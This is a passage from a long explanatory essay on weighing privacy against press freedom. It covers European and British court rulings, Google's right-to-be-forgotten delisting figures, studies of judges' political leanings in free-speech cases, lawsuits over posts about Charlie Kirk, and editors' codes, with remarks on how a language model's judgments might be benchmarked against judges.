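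| Content, form and consequences | Mostly the arrest and trial, with no serious harm shown | Depends on how much medical detail the story includes and how far it spreads |
| Severity of the sanction | Lenient, but enough to deter newspapers | Unknown until a court rules |

The judges thought that playing a police officer increased the public's interest in the actor's arrest. The candidate actually wants to do the job, which is a stronger reason to report on him. But the actor broke the law in a crowded tent, while the candidate went to a clinic. The judges also recalled that they had refused to treat a president's rumoured marital problems or a famous singer's money troubles as matters of general interest. Two careful editors could use the table and reach opposite conclusions about the original letter, though they would have much less trouble with the on-duty letter or the private citizen.

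The factors overlap. The majority held that the public's interest in a criminal case depends partly on how well known the accused is, and then considered his fame again as a separate factor. The severity of the sanction can't help an editor or a language model decide whether to publish, because no court has imposed a sanction at that point. It is on the list because the judges in Strasbourg review what national courts have already done.

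The judgments also show that courts can agree on a factor and still reach different results. One Hamburg court found that the actor was not exceptionally well known and that viewers could tell him apart from his character. The appeals court found that he was very popular, but still ruled against *Bild*. The Strasbourg majority agreed with the appeals court about his fame but reached the opposite result.

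### Who gets to do the weighing

The five dissenting judges in Strasbourg objected mainly that the majority had weighed the two rights again. Under the court's own case law, once national judges have weighed them using the correct factors, the court needs strong reasons to replace their view. Judge López Guerra wrote that the Hamburg courts had done so in detail, and that the majority was acting as one more court of appeal.

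On the same day, the same seventeen judges unanimously let another German ruling stand. In *Von Hannover v Germany* (2012), usually called *Von Hannover (No. 2)*, Princess Caroline of Monaco and her husband sought to ban a photograph of them walking on a skiing holiday. It had appeared with an article about the health of her father, Prince Rainier. According to Index on Censorship, the court accepted that the prince's health was an event of contemporary society and that the couple were beyond doubt public figures. The German courts had refused to ban this photograph, but had banned other holiday pictures of the couple where the accompanying articles were about little more than the holiday.

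So the accompanying text made a picture with no news in it publishable. This approach has the same weakness as the American search for a logical connection, since an editor can usually find a story to justify a private photograph, such as a relative's illness to go with a holiday picture. Sjøvoll (2012) titled her comment on the ruling in *Case Law, Strasbourg* "Unclear clarification".

### Nine judges on one story

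If shared principles produce agreement, the judges in *Campbell v. MGN Limited* (2004), Naomi Campbell's case in the House of Lords, should have agreed. They ruled eight years before the Strasbourg list, but they too weighed the same two rights as equals, and they considered her fame, her past statements, the secret photography and the harm to her. In February 2001 the *Daily Mirror* had reported that Campbell was attending Narcotics Anonymous, a self-help group. It illustrated the story with pictures of her leaving a meeting, taken by a photographer inside a parked car.

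Her lawyer divided the information into five parts: her addiction, the fact that she was in treatment, the name of the group, the details of her attendance, and the photographs. He conceded that the *Mirror* could publish the first two because of her false denials. The judges had to decide only whether it could also publish the rest.

| Court | For Campbell | For the *Mirror* |
|---|---|---|
| High Court | Morland | |
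| Court of Appeal | | Phillips, Chadwick, Keene |
| House of Lords, then Britain's highest court | Hope, Hale, Carswell | Nicholls, Hoffmann |
| Total | 4 | 5 |

Campbell won, although five of the nine judges had sided with the newspaper. Of the 36 possible pairs of judges, only 16 (44%) agreed, the lowest figure possible when nine people choose between two answers. A single case can't show how often judges disagree in general, especially one close enough for both sides to keep appealing. Judges on the same panel also discuss the case with one another. Seven more judges considered it in Strasbourg in 2011 and left Campbell's win in place by six votes to one, but they were deciding whether the British result was acceptable, which is an easier question.

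Lord Hoffmann wrote that the five members of the House of Lords did not differ significantly on the principles. They disagreed about how much the extra details hurt Campbell and how much freedom an editor should have in telling a story he is entitled to publish.

Lord Nicholls thought that naming the group added about as much as saying that someone with a broken limb has it in plaster. Baroness Hale thought it was the kind of information a doctor would write in a patient's notes, and that exposing it could disrupt the treatment. Lord Hoffmann stressed that editors must decide quickly and with less information than a court. He found it strange to hold the *Mirror* liable for a decision that three experienced appeal judges had considered perfectly justified. This is a good argument for leniency towards editors in close cases, but it would give Campbell less protection because judges disagreed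 about her case.

Lord Hope found the case closer than the other judges did. On the text alone, he would have called the balance about even and joined Lords Nicholls and Hoffmann in ruling for the *Mirror*, and Campbell would have lost by three votes to two. He ruled for her because of the photographs, whose captions linked them to her therapy.

Under this reasoning, the private citizen's case is clear. Lord Hoffmann imagined a local newspaper reporting that an ordinary man attends Narcotics Anonymous, and he saw no public interest in it. The sheriff candidate is different because he wants public office. Baroness Hale ranked political speech highest, and she included otherwise private information about elected people that is relevant to their public role. She also accepted that a public figure's health can matter if it affects their ability to do the job. But Lord Hope thought that few parts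 of life need privacy more than a struggle with drugs or alcohol, and the candidate, unlike Campbell, hasn't lied about his struggle. If a newspaper named his clinic, the nine judges would probably divide again.

### Removing a name from search results

Courts decide a few of these cases a year, while Google decides thousands every week. Google has this role because of *Google Spain* (2014), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law and is separate from the court in Strasbourg. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed official notices that property belonging to Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, would be auctioned over his debts. Years later, a search for his name still led to the notices. The Court of Justice ruled that he could ask Google to drop the links, but the newspaper could keep the notices online.

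Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* summarises the ruling as requiring search engines to remove links that are "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive", taking into account the public interest and the person's role in public life. This removal, called delisting, affects only searches for the person's name. The page stays online, and other search terms can still lead to it.

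Someone who wants a link removed fills in a web form. According to Google, staff then review the request manually, sometimes ask for more information, and email a decision, with a brief explanation if they refuse. The person can then complain to a national data protection regulator or go to court. Google's published reasons for keeping a link include a past crime, political office, professional life and the journalistic nature of the page.

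The regulators' own criteria appear in the EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a checklist from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. Reviewers should ask whether the information is still correct and necessary, how sensitive it is, and what role the person plays in public life. Information from someone's childhood gets extra protection. The checklist gives three examples:

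- A company directory still lists a person who left ten years ago. The search engine should remove the link.
- An adult wants to hide an embarrassing forum post from when they were 14. The search engine should normally remove it.
- A senior official wants to hide an article about a recent corruption scandal in their office. The search engine may refuse.

Delisting also departs from the equal ranking of the two rights. In *Google Spain* the judges held that a person's privacy normally overrides the public's interest in finding a page through their name. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a search engine must remove a link after an objection unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds to keep it. Lord Hope found the text of the *Mirror* article evenly balanced and would have let the newspaper win, because whoever restricts speech must justify doing so, but if Campbell asked Google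 to delist the article, Google would have to resolve the same tie in her favor.

These positions are compatible, because removing a link does less damage to speech than banning a story. But a chatbot's developer has to decide which one applies. If a voter types the sheriff candidate's name and asks about a drinking problem, the answer works much like the results of a name search. If a reporter pastes in the letter, the model's role is closer to that of a newsroom assistant. The same evenly balanced facts could therefore justify declining to answer the voter but summarizing the letter for the reporter.

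Suppose the candidate loses, returns to private life and asks Google six years later to delist a story about the original letter. He would have a strong case, since the information is medical and voters are no longer deciding whether to elect him. If he had won and were still sheriff, Google could reasonably refuse.

### What the removal figures measure

By mid-February 2025, the latest date in Google's published totals, the company had received 1,728,375 requests to remove 6,809,234 links. It had removed 3,028,798 links, or 51.3% of those it had decided on, and kept 2,876,931. In the last year of that period, people asked it to remove about 816,000 links, or nearly 16,000 a week.

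Google's removal rate has risen over time. ITPro's *Google refuses to touch 59% of "right to be forgotten" links* put removals at about 41% in 2015, and Fortune (2018) reported 43.4% by February 2018. Because these are running totals, Google must have removed roughly 56% of the links it decided on after that date. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and may have raised the rate by putting the burden of proof on search engines. People may also have sent stronger requests, or reviewers may have become more generous, and the totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

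Most requests are also very different from the sheriff candidate's. Since 2016, private individuals have made 90.7% of them, and politicians and officials less than 2%. ITPro's *Google receives 2.4 million right to be forgotten requests* describes Google's study of the first three years of requests, which found two dominant types: personal information on social media and in directories, and legal history and professional information from news outlets and government pages. Google has removed about 86% of the links people reported to one French telephone directory, but only 34% of those to YouTube. Removing an old phone number from search results requires very little judgment about the public interest, so a model could match Google's decisions on thousands of directory links and still judge news stories poorly.

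National differences need the same caution. In 2015 Google approved 37% of British requests, below its overall rate. Its reviewers could have been stricter with British people, but British people could equally have asked about different pages. The three-year study attributed regional variation partly to local attitudes to privacy, media norms and government practices. Swedish law, for example, makes much population and tax information public, and four of the ten websites from which Google has removed the most links are Swedish. The number of requests can also change quickly. Polskie Radio (2026) reported that requests from Poland rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025.

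To check whether the decisions are consistent, a researcher would need to see similar cases and the reasons for each decision. Google publishes short anonymised examples, which suggest that reviewers consider recognisable factors. They removed 12 links about an Austrian who had faced legal proceedings over nationalist lyrics on a fraternity invitation, because the person had been a student with no political role. They kept 11 links about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional practice, some of which also mentioned the politician's sexual orientation. They cited the politician's current public role, though the politician had also disclosed the orientation in a book. Reviewers could not hide the orientation alone, because they can only keep or remove a whole link. Google also chose which examples to publish, so they can't replace a random sample.

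### Old crimes in a newspaper's archive

Delisting leaves the original article intact. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the Strasbourg court decided whether a newspaper could be made to change the article itself. In 1994 the Belgian daily *Le Soir* had named a doctor who caused a fatal car crash after drinking. He served his sentence and obtained legal rehabilitation in 2006. Two years later the newspaper put its archive online, where a search for his name brought up the article. Belgian courts ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the name with an X in the online version.

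The Strasbourg judges upheld the order by twelve votes to five. For online archives they used a longer list of factors:

- the nature of the archived information
- the time since the events and since publication
- whether the information is still of interest today
- how well known the person is, and their conduct since the events
- the harm from keeping the information online
- how easily people can find it
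- the effect of the order on press freedom

The doctor was a private person, the crash was long past, and the article could affect him like a criminal record. The printed edition still contained his name, so historians lost little. A Californian in his position would have lost under *Gates* if the facts came from public court records. The dissenters in *Hurbain* preferred to leave the archive intact. They were reasonably concerned that a newspaper that must reconsider every old story on request may remove names to save work.

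The passage of time matters much more in European law than in American law, but it doesn't always favor the person's privacy. If the doctor ran for sheriff, his old conviction would regain some public interest. The candidate with the twenty-year-old letter has a stronger case for privacy than the doctor because he only sought treatment, but running for office weakens it.

### What a list of factors buys

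A list of factors makes some mistakes visible and helps to locate disagreements. Lord Nicholls criticised the trial judge in *Campbell* for apparently giving no weight to the newspaper's freedom of expression, and readers can check that criticism against the judgment. They can also see that the Hamburg courts in *Axel Springer* differed over the actor's fame, and that Lord Hope in *Campbell* changed sides because of the photographs. The American test of public concern gives readers less to compare between cases.

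But none of the lists gives its factors fixed weights, so nobody can use one to prove that Lord Hope gave the photographs too much importance. A judge who has already decided can also describe each factor in a way that supports the result. The judges could have added weights, but a formula strict enough to settle *Campbell* would have decided some other cases badly, as any rule does. The EDPB's checklist partly solves these problems, because its examples settle easy requests almost as rules would, and its burden of proof settles requests where the factors are evenly balanced.

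These benefits depend on whoever decides giving reasons. In October 2026 a Milan court ordered Google to change how it handles removal requests, after members of the digital rights association Algopolio brought a collective case. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reports that the judges found Google's replies too standardised and automated to comply with the GDPR. Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google di modificare le* (2026) reports that they gave the company until 15 November to let people submit supporting documents and to explain refusals in terms they can understand. Google told Sky TG24 that it disagreed and would appeal.

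The order concerns Google's procedure and does not change the test for removal, but it could still change results. If Google tells the former sheriff candidate only that the story is in the public interest, he has no specific reason to dispute, whereas if it says it treated him as a public figure, he can send proof that he lost the election six years ago and has not run for anything since.

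## How much judges disagree, and whether politics explains it

The nine British judges who disagreed in Naomi Campbell's case all ruled on the same facts, so their disagreement is easy to see. Most disagreements are harder to identify because judges usually decide different cases, and three things can make their results differ.

The facts may differ, as they do between the on-duty letter and the original one. Judges also vary at random. Two judges can disagree about the same letter because one happens to find the medical details more shocking, but over many cases such differences roughly cancel out, while systematic leanings do not. Some judges have a leaning on the issue itself and side with newspapers more often than their colleagues do, whoever the story is about. Others lean towards a political side, and would release the letter if the sheriff candidate belonged to the opposing party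 but not if he belonged to their own. A swap test detects only the leaning towards a political side.

### Whose speech the justices protect

Epstein, Parker and Segal (2014), in *Do Justices Defend the Speech They Hate?*, looked for that kind of leaning on the US Supreme Court. They analysed 4,519 votes by 33 justices in the 516 free-expression cases that the Court decided after argument in its 1953 to 2010 terms. They scored each justice from conservative to liberal using newspaper editorials from before the justice's appointment, so the scores did not depend on the votes they wanted to explain. They also labelled each speaker's politics, counting opponents of abortion as conservative, for example, and war protesters who burned flags as liberal.

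Their statistical model also accounted for factors such as the lower court's ruling. It estimated that the most liberal justices had about a 90% chance of supporting a liberal speaker and a 58% chance of supporting a conservative one. For the most conservative justices, the chances were 15% for a liberal speaker and 47% for a conservative one. Liberal justices therefore protected speech more overall, but both groups favored speakers from their own side by an estimated 32 percentage points.

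The raw percentages for individual justices vary a good deal:

| Justice | Support for liberal speakers | Support for conservative speakers | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall | 85.2% | 65.1% | 266 |
| Brennan | 84.7% | 68.7% | 381 |
| Stevens | 62.8% | 46.9% | 260 |
| Breyer | 40.0% | 38.1% | 87 |
| Kennedy | 43.2% | 67.7% | 143 |
| Scalia | 20.7% | 65.2% | 161 |
| Alito | 9.1% | 53.9% | 24 |

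William Brennan, the dissenter in *Connick*, supported conservative speakers slightly more often than Antonin Scalia did, though they served together for only a few years and so mostly heard different cases. Brennan often supported speakers in general and supported liberal ones even more often, which suggests both a general sympathy for free-speech claims and a political preference. Stephen Breyer supported liberal and conservative speakers at almost the same rate.

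### An argument over labels

In *Free Expression, In-Group Bias, and the Court's Conservatives*, the law professor Todd Pettys (2015) checked about a quarter of the cases and concluded that many of the labels were wrong or doubtful. Three of the cases involved government employees who had lost their jobs on security grounds and had made no free-speech claim. The researchers had given the liberal label to lawyers who wanted to mail advertisements to potential clients, but the conservative label to an accountant who wanted to do the same. They had counted the funeral picketers in *Snyder* as conservative speakers, although it is hard to imagine a conservative justice feeling kinship with people who celebrated the deaths of American soldiers.

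In another case, the Republican, Democratic and Libertarian parties jointly challenged a Washington State election law, and the researchers labelled the speakers conservative. Two of the researchers had independently labelled every speaker from the years that included this case, and they almost never disagreed. Their agreement showed only that they shared an approach, which may have been wrong.

Pettys then counted the votes of Samuel Alito and John Roberts again, removing or relabelling the doubtful cases. By this count, Alito had supported 5 of 10 conservative speakers and 2 of 8 liberal ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Roberts had supported 6 of 10 and 2 of 10. Most of the remaining gap came from campaign finance cases, in which both men had voted for every challenger, including a Democrat. They may think that spending limits hurt Republicans, or they may object to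 the limits whoever is affected, and the votes fit both explanations.

Epstein, Parker and Segal replied to the critique in September 2014, before a law review published it. In *A Response to a Critique of Our Study on In-Group Bias*, they counted 36 challenges and rejected 29 as disagreements about coding rules. They argued, for instance, that a challenge to an election law is liberal if it aims to include more people in politics, whichever party brings it. They corrected the other seven cases and reran the analysis, with almost the same results. Alito's support for conservative speakers fell to 46.2%. Roberts's support for liberal speakers fell from 15.4% to 7.7%, which widened the gap between his support for conservative and liberal speakers.

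The legal commentator Whelan raised the more basic question of whether the label should describe the litigant or the litigant's cause. In the final version of their study, published in 2018, Epstein and colleagues labelled the message, and they found the same pattern when they labelled the speaker instead. The pattern also held when they extended the data to 530 cases and 4,644 votes, and in a separate test on the 251 cases that raised no other legal issue.

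In the raw totals, liberal justices voted for 76.3% of liberal messages and 54.7% of conservative ones, while conservative justices voted for 37.6% of liberal messages and 57.1% of conservative ones. Moderate justices, who should not have strongly favoured either side, voted almost the same way as conservative justices, at 37.7% and 54.7%. Some of those moderates leaned right, but conservative speakers may also have brought stronger cases on average. If so, the raw figures overstate how much conservative justices favoured their own side and understate how much liberal justices did.

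No analysis of past votes can rule this out, because the Court never hears the same case twice with only the politics changed, but experiments can make that comparison. In a 2012 experiment that Epstein and colleagues describe, Dan Kahan and others showed people a video of a demonstration. They told half of the viewers that the protesters opposed abortion and the other half that the protesters opposed the military's policy on gay soldiers. Liberals tended to see violence when they thought the protesters were against abortion, and conservatives when they thought the protesters supported gay rights. The participants were not judges, but other experiments, which gave real judges short written cases, have also found that the judges favoured their own group.

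Pettys was right to object to headlines about individual justices, since the data include only 24 votes by Alito and 27 by Roberts. The finding for the Court as a whole is much more reliable because it rests on thousands of votes and several ways of labelling them, and it matches the experiments. The size of the leaning is less certain.

### Appeals judges in employment cases

The Supreme Court chooses unusually contentious cases, so politics might matter less in lower courts. One analysis covered 507 votes that appeals judges cast in 169 free-speech cases brought by school employees between 1968 and 2014. Its main finding was that school employees won less often after *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Republican and Democratic appointees both voted for employers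 more often after the ruling, so party loyalty can't explain the shift.

In cases brought by police officers, party mattered more. Boyd (2020) analysed 327 votes in 109 appeals decisions and found that Democratic appointees were 1.87 times as likely as Republican appointees to side with the officer. Because she used logistic regression, this figure is best read as a ratio of odds, and the difference in likelihood is smaller than it suggests. If Republican appointees voted for officers 30% of the time, Democratic appointees would do so about 45% of the time. Boyd found no significant change after *Garcetti*. An analysis of 163 votes by trial judges in similar police cases also found that party was the only factor with a significant effect.

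Results from other areas of law are mixed. Researchers who coded appeals-court votes on commercial speech, such as advertising, found no sign of political influence in the full set of cases but some in subsets. *The Pervasive Influence of Ideology at the Federal Circuit Courts* draws on about 670,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020 and reports that judges' party is associated with outcomes well beyond the controversial subjects. *Judicial Ideology as a Check on Executive Power* concludes from earlier work that a judge's politics usually have only a modest effect outside the Supreme Court. The last two findings are compatible because 670,000 cases are enough to detect a very small effect.

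The employment studies also measure judges' leanings on the issue. They show that Democratic appointees are somewhat more likely to side with a police officer against his department, but they don't show whether this tendency is stronger when the officer is a Democrat.

### Posts about Charlie Kirk

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. Employers and officials then fired, suspended or investigated more than 600 people over their comments about his death, according to a Reuters count that the Boston public broadcaster GBH cited in June 2026. Private companies can usually dismiss people for their opinions. Government employers must satisfy the *Pickering* and *Connick* tests, in which courts first decide whether the speech addressed a matter of public concern and, if it did, weigh it against disruption at work.

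The lawsuits that followed come closest to a natural experiment in this area, because within a year many judges had to rule on critical posts about the same event.

| Who sued | Judge's appointing president | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, South Dakota | Clinton | For him | Many complaints, but no evidence of disrupted teaching |
| Biologist, Florida | Obama | Against her, then for her | Too little evidence at first; later, her allegations were enough for the suit to continue |
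| Teacher, Iowa | Obama | Mostly for her | Her speech rights outweighed harm to the school district |
| Academic, Tennessee | Trump | Against her | Speech not protected, and harm to the academic environment |
| Executive assistant, Mississippi | Reagan | Against her | Extensive evidence of disruption |
| Health worker, Arkansas | Trump | For her, in part | Agency conceded public concern |
| Two teachers, Iowa | Obama | Against them | Federal courts should not interrupt state proceedings |

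Public concern was rarely in dispute. Bacon (2026), in *First Amendment Issues with Private Social Media Posts of Government Employees*, a guide for government lawyers, advises that employees will almost always win on that question. Bloomberg Government's *Arkansas Health Worker Fired for Kirk Posts Can Proceed With Suit* (2026) reports that the Arkansas agency had conceded the point. According to an account on Spill, the employer in a suit by a man named McVeigh argued only about the balancing test, so the judge assumed that the posts were of public concern.

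The Tennessee case may be an exception. By Bacon's account, the academic had written much the same thing as the South Dakota professor, but the judge held that it was not protected political speech. The judge also accepted the employer's evidence of harm, which could have decided the case on its own. If the first holding stands, two judges have classified nearly the same words as different kinds of speech, as the justices did with Sheila Myers's questionnaire.

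Otherwise the courts divided over disruption. The South Dakota university said it had received hundreds of calls and messages about its professor. The judge replied that neither the professor's classes nor the campus had been disrupted, and warned against a "heckler's veto", in which people silence a speaker by objecting loudly enough. In the Mississippi case, the university showed that it had cancelled a student event and sent police to patrol near the office, where staff feared for their safety. Its evidence of disruption was much stronger, so the two judges may not have disagreed.

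They were also working under different rules. Bacon explains that the appeals court that covers South Dakota requires an employer to produce evidence of disruption before it does any balancing, while the other appeals courts go straight to the balancing. Bacon found no ruling in that region in which an employer had shown enough disruption and then lost, so the evidence practically decides the case there. Two judges with identical values could reach different results because they sit in different states.

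The Florida biologist's case shows how far the outcome can depend on what a judge has been told, even when the judge and the post stay the same. In November 2025 Judge Mark Walker declined to order her reinstatement. He noted that her lawyers had not cross-examined the state's witness, and said he could not rule out disruption on such a "sparse record" (WUSF, 2025). A month later he let her suit continue. The agency had told the court about "hundreds" of complaints, but GBH reports that it could produce only dozens, and the court sanctioned it. The state then settled for $485,000.

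### Who complains, and about whom

In *Yet Again with the Heckler's Veto in a Government Employee Speech Case*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that the size of the public reaction often decides cases about government employees' speech, partly because judges can measure it. He thinks this gives campaigners an unfortunate incentive to complain often and angrily enough to get someone fired. One argument for considering the reaction is that an employee whom clients no longer trust may be unable to do the job. But doing so makes the protection of speech depend partly on how well its opponents organise.

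The same approach has hurt some employees whose posts offended the left and helped others. Bacon describes a white teacher at a mostly Black high school who lost her suit in 2025. Students, a parent and a colleague had complained about her posts on the George Floyd protests. A court also ruled against Philadelphia police officers whose posts had led to protests outside headquarters. But an Arkansas firefighter won the right to continue his suit over an image that his mayor considered racist. Angry calls had jammed the city's phone lines, yet the appeals judges called the evidence of disruption "thin" because the fire service had kept working normally. The South Dakota judge later applied the same reasoning to a post attacking Kirk, so at least one legal standard has protected speakers on both sides.

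The appointing president's party does not predict the Kirk rulings well. Democratic and Republican appointees each ruled both for and against employees. Two more Trump appointees also ruled in different directions. Alan Albright refused to stop Texas from investigating teachers over their posts, according to Courier Texas, while Timothy Kelly refused to dismiss a Coast Guard contractor's suit in September 2026, according to Raw Story's *Judge rules against Hegseth in wrongful termination case* (2026). But with so few rulings, a leaning as large as the one Boyd found could easily go undetected, especially when the judges were answering different procedural questions. For example, Fox News reported that the judge in the two Iowa teachers' case called the circumstances "deeply troubling" but ruled against them because the state's proceedings were not over.

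### The cases that never reach a ruling

By June 2026 several employees had settled. GBH lists payments of $125,000 to an Iowa public defender, $145,000 to the Iowa teacher, $225,000 to an Indiana health educator and $500,000 to a Tennessee professor, who also got his job back. The public defender's office had received one complaint and one question from a news outlet. A retired police officer received a larger payment of $835,000, but his case was different in kind because a Tennessee sheriff had jailed him for 37 days over a meme.

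These results, which make employees look very successful, cover only a handful of the more than 600 people in the Reuters count. A free-speech group was following nine more federal cases. Most of the others worked for private companies, accepted their punishment, resolved the matter quietly or are still waiting. An employee with a weak claim may never find a lawyer, and an employer with weak evidence has good reason to pay before a judge sees it. Either side may settle a strong case to avoid the cost of going to court. A settlement therefore reflects what the parties thought the dispute was worth, but not whether a judge would have called the post a matter of public concern.

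The cases that remain tend to be ones both sides think they can win, and appeals narrow the sample again because the loser must think another court might disagree. Epstein and colleagues counted 3,861 free-expression cases before federal trial judges from 1953 to 2012, about seven times as many as in their Supreme Court data. Judges probably agree much more often across all disputes than in the famous ones.

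Selection can also distort comparisons over time. After *Garcetti*, employees with claims about their official duties had less reason to sue, so the cases before and after that ruling probably differed. Connolly and Wasserman (2020), in *Free Speech in Public Employment*, tried to avoid this problem when they studied a later Supreme Court ruling on employee speech. They compared cases decided before the ruling with cases pending when it was issued, whose parties had gone to court before they knew the new law. They stress the importance of such selection effects for any claim that judges have changed their behaviour.

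### A baseline for a model

Counting pairs of judges, as with *Campbell*, gives a rough idea of how often judges agree in hard cases. The justices split five to four in *Connick*, so 16 of the 36 possible pairs agreed, or 44%. In *Snyder* they split eight to one, and 28 pairs agreed, or 78%. A model that matched individual judges about that often on cases this hard would do about as well as another judge, but the same score on ordinary cases would be poor. The Kirk suits suggest that judges nearly always agree about public concern when the subject is national news. A model could match them there by answering yes every time, which would produce high raw agreement but a kappa close to zero.

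A fair test would include the easy cases that never reach an appeal as well as the hard ones that do, and would give the model the same evidence the judge had. If a model given only the post disagreed with the Mississippi judge, the most likely reason would be missing information.

Human performance is a worse standard for how neutral a model should be. A model whose support for a speaker varied by 32 points depending on the speaker's politics would be about as partisan as the most ideological justices, and nobody should accept that. Judges with opposite leanings sit on the same panels and can overrule one another, which reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, whereas a widely used chatbot would apply the same leaning to every candidate for sheriff in the country.

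## How editors decide what to publish about a person

Editors make these decisions earlier than judges and far more often, and few people outside the newsroom hear about the stories they reject. If the clinic letter reached a county newspaper, its editor would have to consider whether readers would want the story and whether it would be right to publish it. Researchers have studied which stories editors select, and professional codes are meant to define when an intrusion is justified.

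### What gets into the paper

In 1965 Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge proposed twelve factors that make a foreign event more likely to become news, using four Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. The factors include whether the event is unexpected, negative or easy to understand, and whether it involves powerful countries or famous people. In *What Is News?* (2001), Harcup and O'Neill checked the factors against three British dailies and proposed their own list of ten "news values".

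Harcup and O'Neill (2016) tested that list too in *What is news?*, a follow-up with the same main title. They coded 711 lead stories on the news pages of ten British papers from November 2014, and 25 of the year's most shared British news stories on Facebook and Twitter.

| News value | Newspaper lead stories | Most shared stories |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 62% | 56% |
| Surprise | 49% | 64% |
| Entertainment | 47% | 68% |
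| Power elite | 30% | 12% |
| Celebrity | 20% | 20% |

A story can have several values, so the columns total more than 100%. The sample of shared stories is tiny, but it suggests that readers share stories about powerful people less often than editors print them. The researchers then expanded their list to fifteen values by adding exclusivity, conflict, drama, striking pictures or sound, and "shareability".

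None of the fifteen news values counts against publishing, and several get stronger as the harm increases. A photograph of the sheriff candidate in a clinic gown would make the story more surprising, more visual and more shareable, but it would also be a much worse intrusion than the letter alone. News values can explain why an editor wanted that photograph without justifying the decision to print it. Harcup and O'Neill don't claim that the list justifies publishing. They offer it as a tool for analysis and accept that there is some truth in the "It just is!" that journalists often give when asked why something is news.

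The list also explains editors' choices less well than the percentages suggest, because the researchers coded only stories that editors had chosen. If 62% of the rejected stories were bad news too, being bad news gave a story no advantage. The researchers also settled their disagreements by consensus and did not report how often they had first agreed. Some values are harder to recognise than others. Andersen's *The Learnability Hierarchy of News Values* found that software trained on Danish news detected unexpectedness well but was less successful with elite status, which often depends on context outside the sentence.

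### What an editor has to show

Most national and regional newspapers in Britain have signed contracts with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a regulator that handles complaints under the Editors' Code of Practice. Under the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's current text, *The Code in full*, everyone is entitled to respect for their physical and mental health, and editors are expected to justify any intrusion into private life without consent. The code also restricts publishing documents removed without authority, so publishing a leaked letter could break two clauses.

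Both clauses allow exceptions in the public interest. The code gives examples of what that includes:

- exposing crime or serious impropriety
- protecting public health or safety
- preventing a person or organisation from misleading the public
- disclosing a failure, or likely failure, to meet an obligation
- disclosing a miscarriage of justice
- contributing to a matter of public debate
- disclosing an attempt to conceal any of these

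The on-duty letter meets the first condition easily. An editor who wanted to print the original letter could appeal to public safety or to the election debate, and since the list is open-ended, she could probably find a ground for almost any story about a candidate. The code therefore asks for more than a ground. As the Editors’ Code of Practice Committee's *The Editors’ Codebook* (2026) explains, an editor must demonstrate three things to IPSO:

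1. She reasonably believed that publication would serve the public interest.
2. The intrusion was proportionate to that interest, which may fail if she could have got the material another way.
3. She made the decision deliberately beforehand, and can explain in detail what evidence she had and what discussions took place.

The handbook suggests keeping a simple written record made at the time, such as an email, with the decision, the evidence and an outline of the public interest. This isn't required, but it is good advice. An editor who must explain herself after a complaint has an incentive to remember better arguments than the ones she used. An email sent before publication is much stronger evidence of her reasons than her later account, though she could still have written it to justify a decision she had already made.

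Seven provisions have no public-interest defence. One is the provision on accuracy, so an editor who carelessly printed a forged clinic letter could not use the importance of the election as a defence. Another is the provision on discrimination, which bars details of a person's physical or mental illness unless they are "genuinely relevant to the story". If IPSO treated alcohol dependence as an illness, the editor would have to show that the treatment was relevant to the candidate's fitness for office before relying on any public-interest argument.

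The *Guardian* does not belong to IPSO but has adopted the same list of examples. Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026) tells journalists to discuss the public interest with senior editors at the outset if they may rely on it. It also requires an exceptional public interest to override the interests of anyone aged 17 or under, while the Editors' Code requires this only for children under 16. Two editors who each followed their own code could therefore disagree about whether to publish a story about a 16-year-old.

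American journalists have no equivalent regulator. In the best-known American code, the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ, 2014) tells journalists to "balance the public's need for information against potential harm or discomfort". The code gives private people more control over information about themselves than it gives public figures and others who seek power, influence or attention. It warns that legal access to information is not an ethical justification for publishing it, and tells journalists to avoid pandering to lurid curiosity.

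The SPJ's 1996 code set a higher bar, stating that only an overriding public need could justify intruding on anyone's privacy. The 2014 version dropped that sentence and told journalists to weigh the consequences. The difference could be decisive for the original clinic letter, because an editor could think the public's need slightly outweighs the harm but isn't overriding.

Members of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) approved another revision of its code of ethics in October 2026, with 93% in favour. The revised code keeps the four main principles, including "Minimize Harm", and remains voluntary, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) describes a drafting session at which members spent thirteen and a half hours over two days arguing about clauses and punctuation.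 The SPJ asks journalists to explain their ethical choices to the public but cannot force an editor to do so.

### One editor's rejected stories

A researcher studying how editors choose stories needs to see the ones they rejected. In 1949, David Manning White persuaded a wire editor he called "Mr. Gates", at a newspaper in the American Midwest, to keep everything that arrived from three news agencies during one week and to write on each rejected story why he had not used it. Gates rejected about nine-tenths of the material.

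White published the results in 1950. Gates had written about 1,300 reasons for rejecting stories. Roughly two-thirds were practical, such as a lack of space or a better version of the same story. The rest were judgments that the event was not worth reporting, such as "propaganda" or "not interesting". Gates admitted to a prejudice against the Catholic Church and said that he did not help it much. White concluded that news selection was highly subjective.

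Paul Snider repeated the exercise with Gates in 1966. Gates now ran fewer human-interest stories and more about war, as might be expected during the Vietnam War. Snider found that Gates still picked stories he liked and stories he believed his readers wanted.

Both studies are famous as evidence that news depends on who selects it, but they don't show how much. No second editor chose from the same pile, so nobody knows whether another editor would have made the same choices. The repeat study doesn't measure consistency either, because it used different stories. In 1977 the sociologist Paul Hirsch pointed out that Gates had used each type of story in roughly the proportion the agencies supplied. His tastes may have determined which crime stories ran, while the agencies' supply largely determined how many. Some recent comparisons with language models, by contrast, had several editors judge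 the same stories.

### Journalists' politics and their decisions

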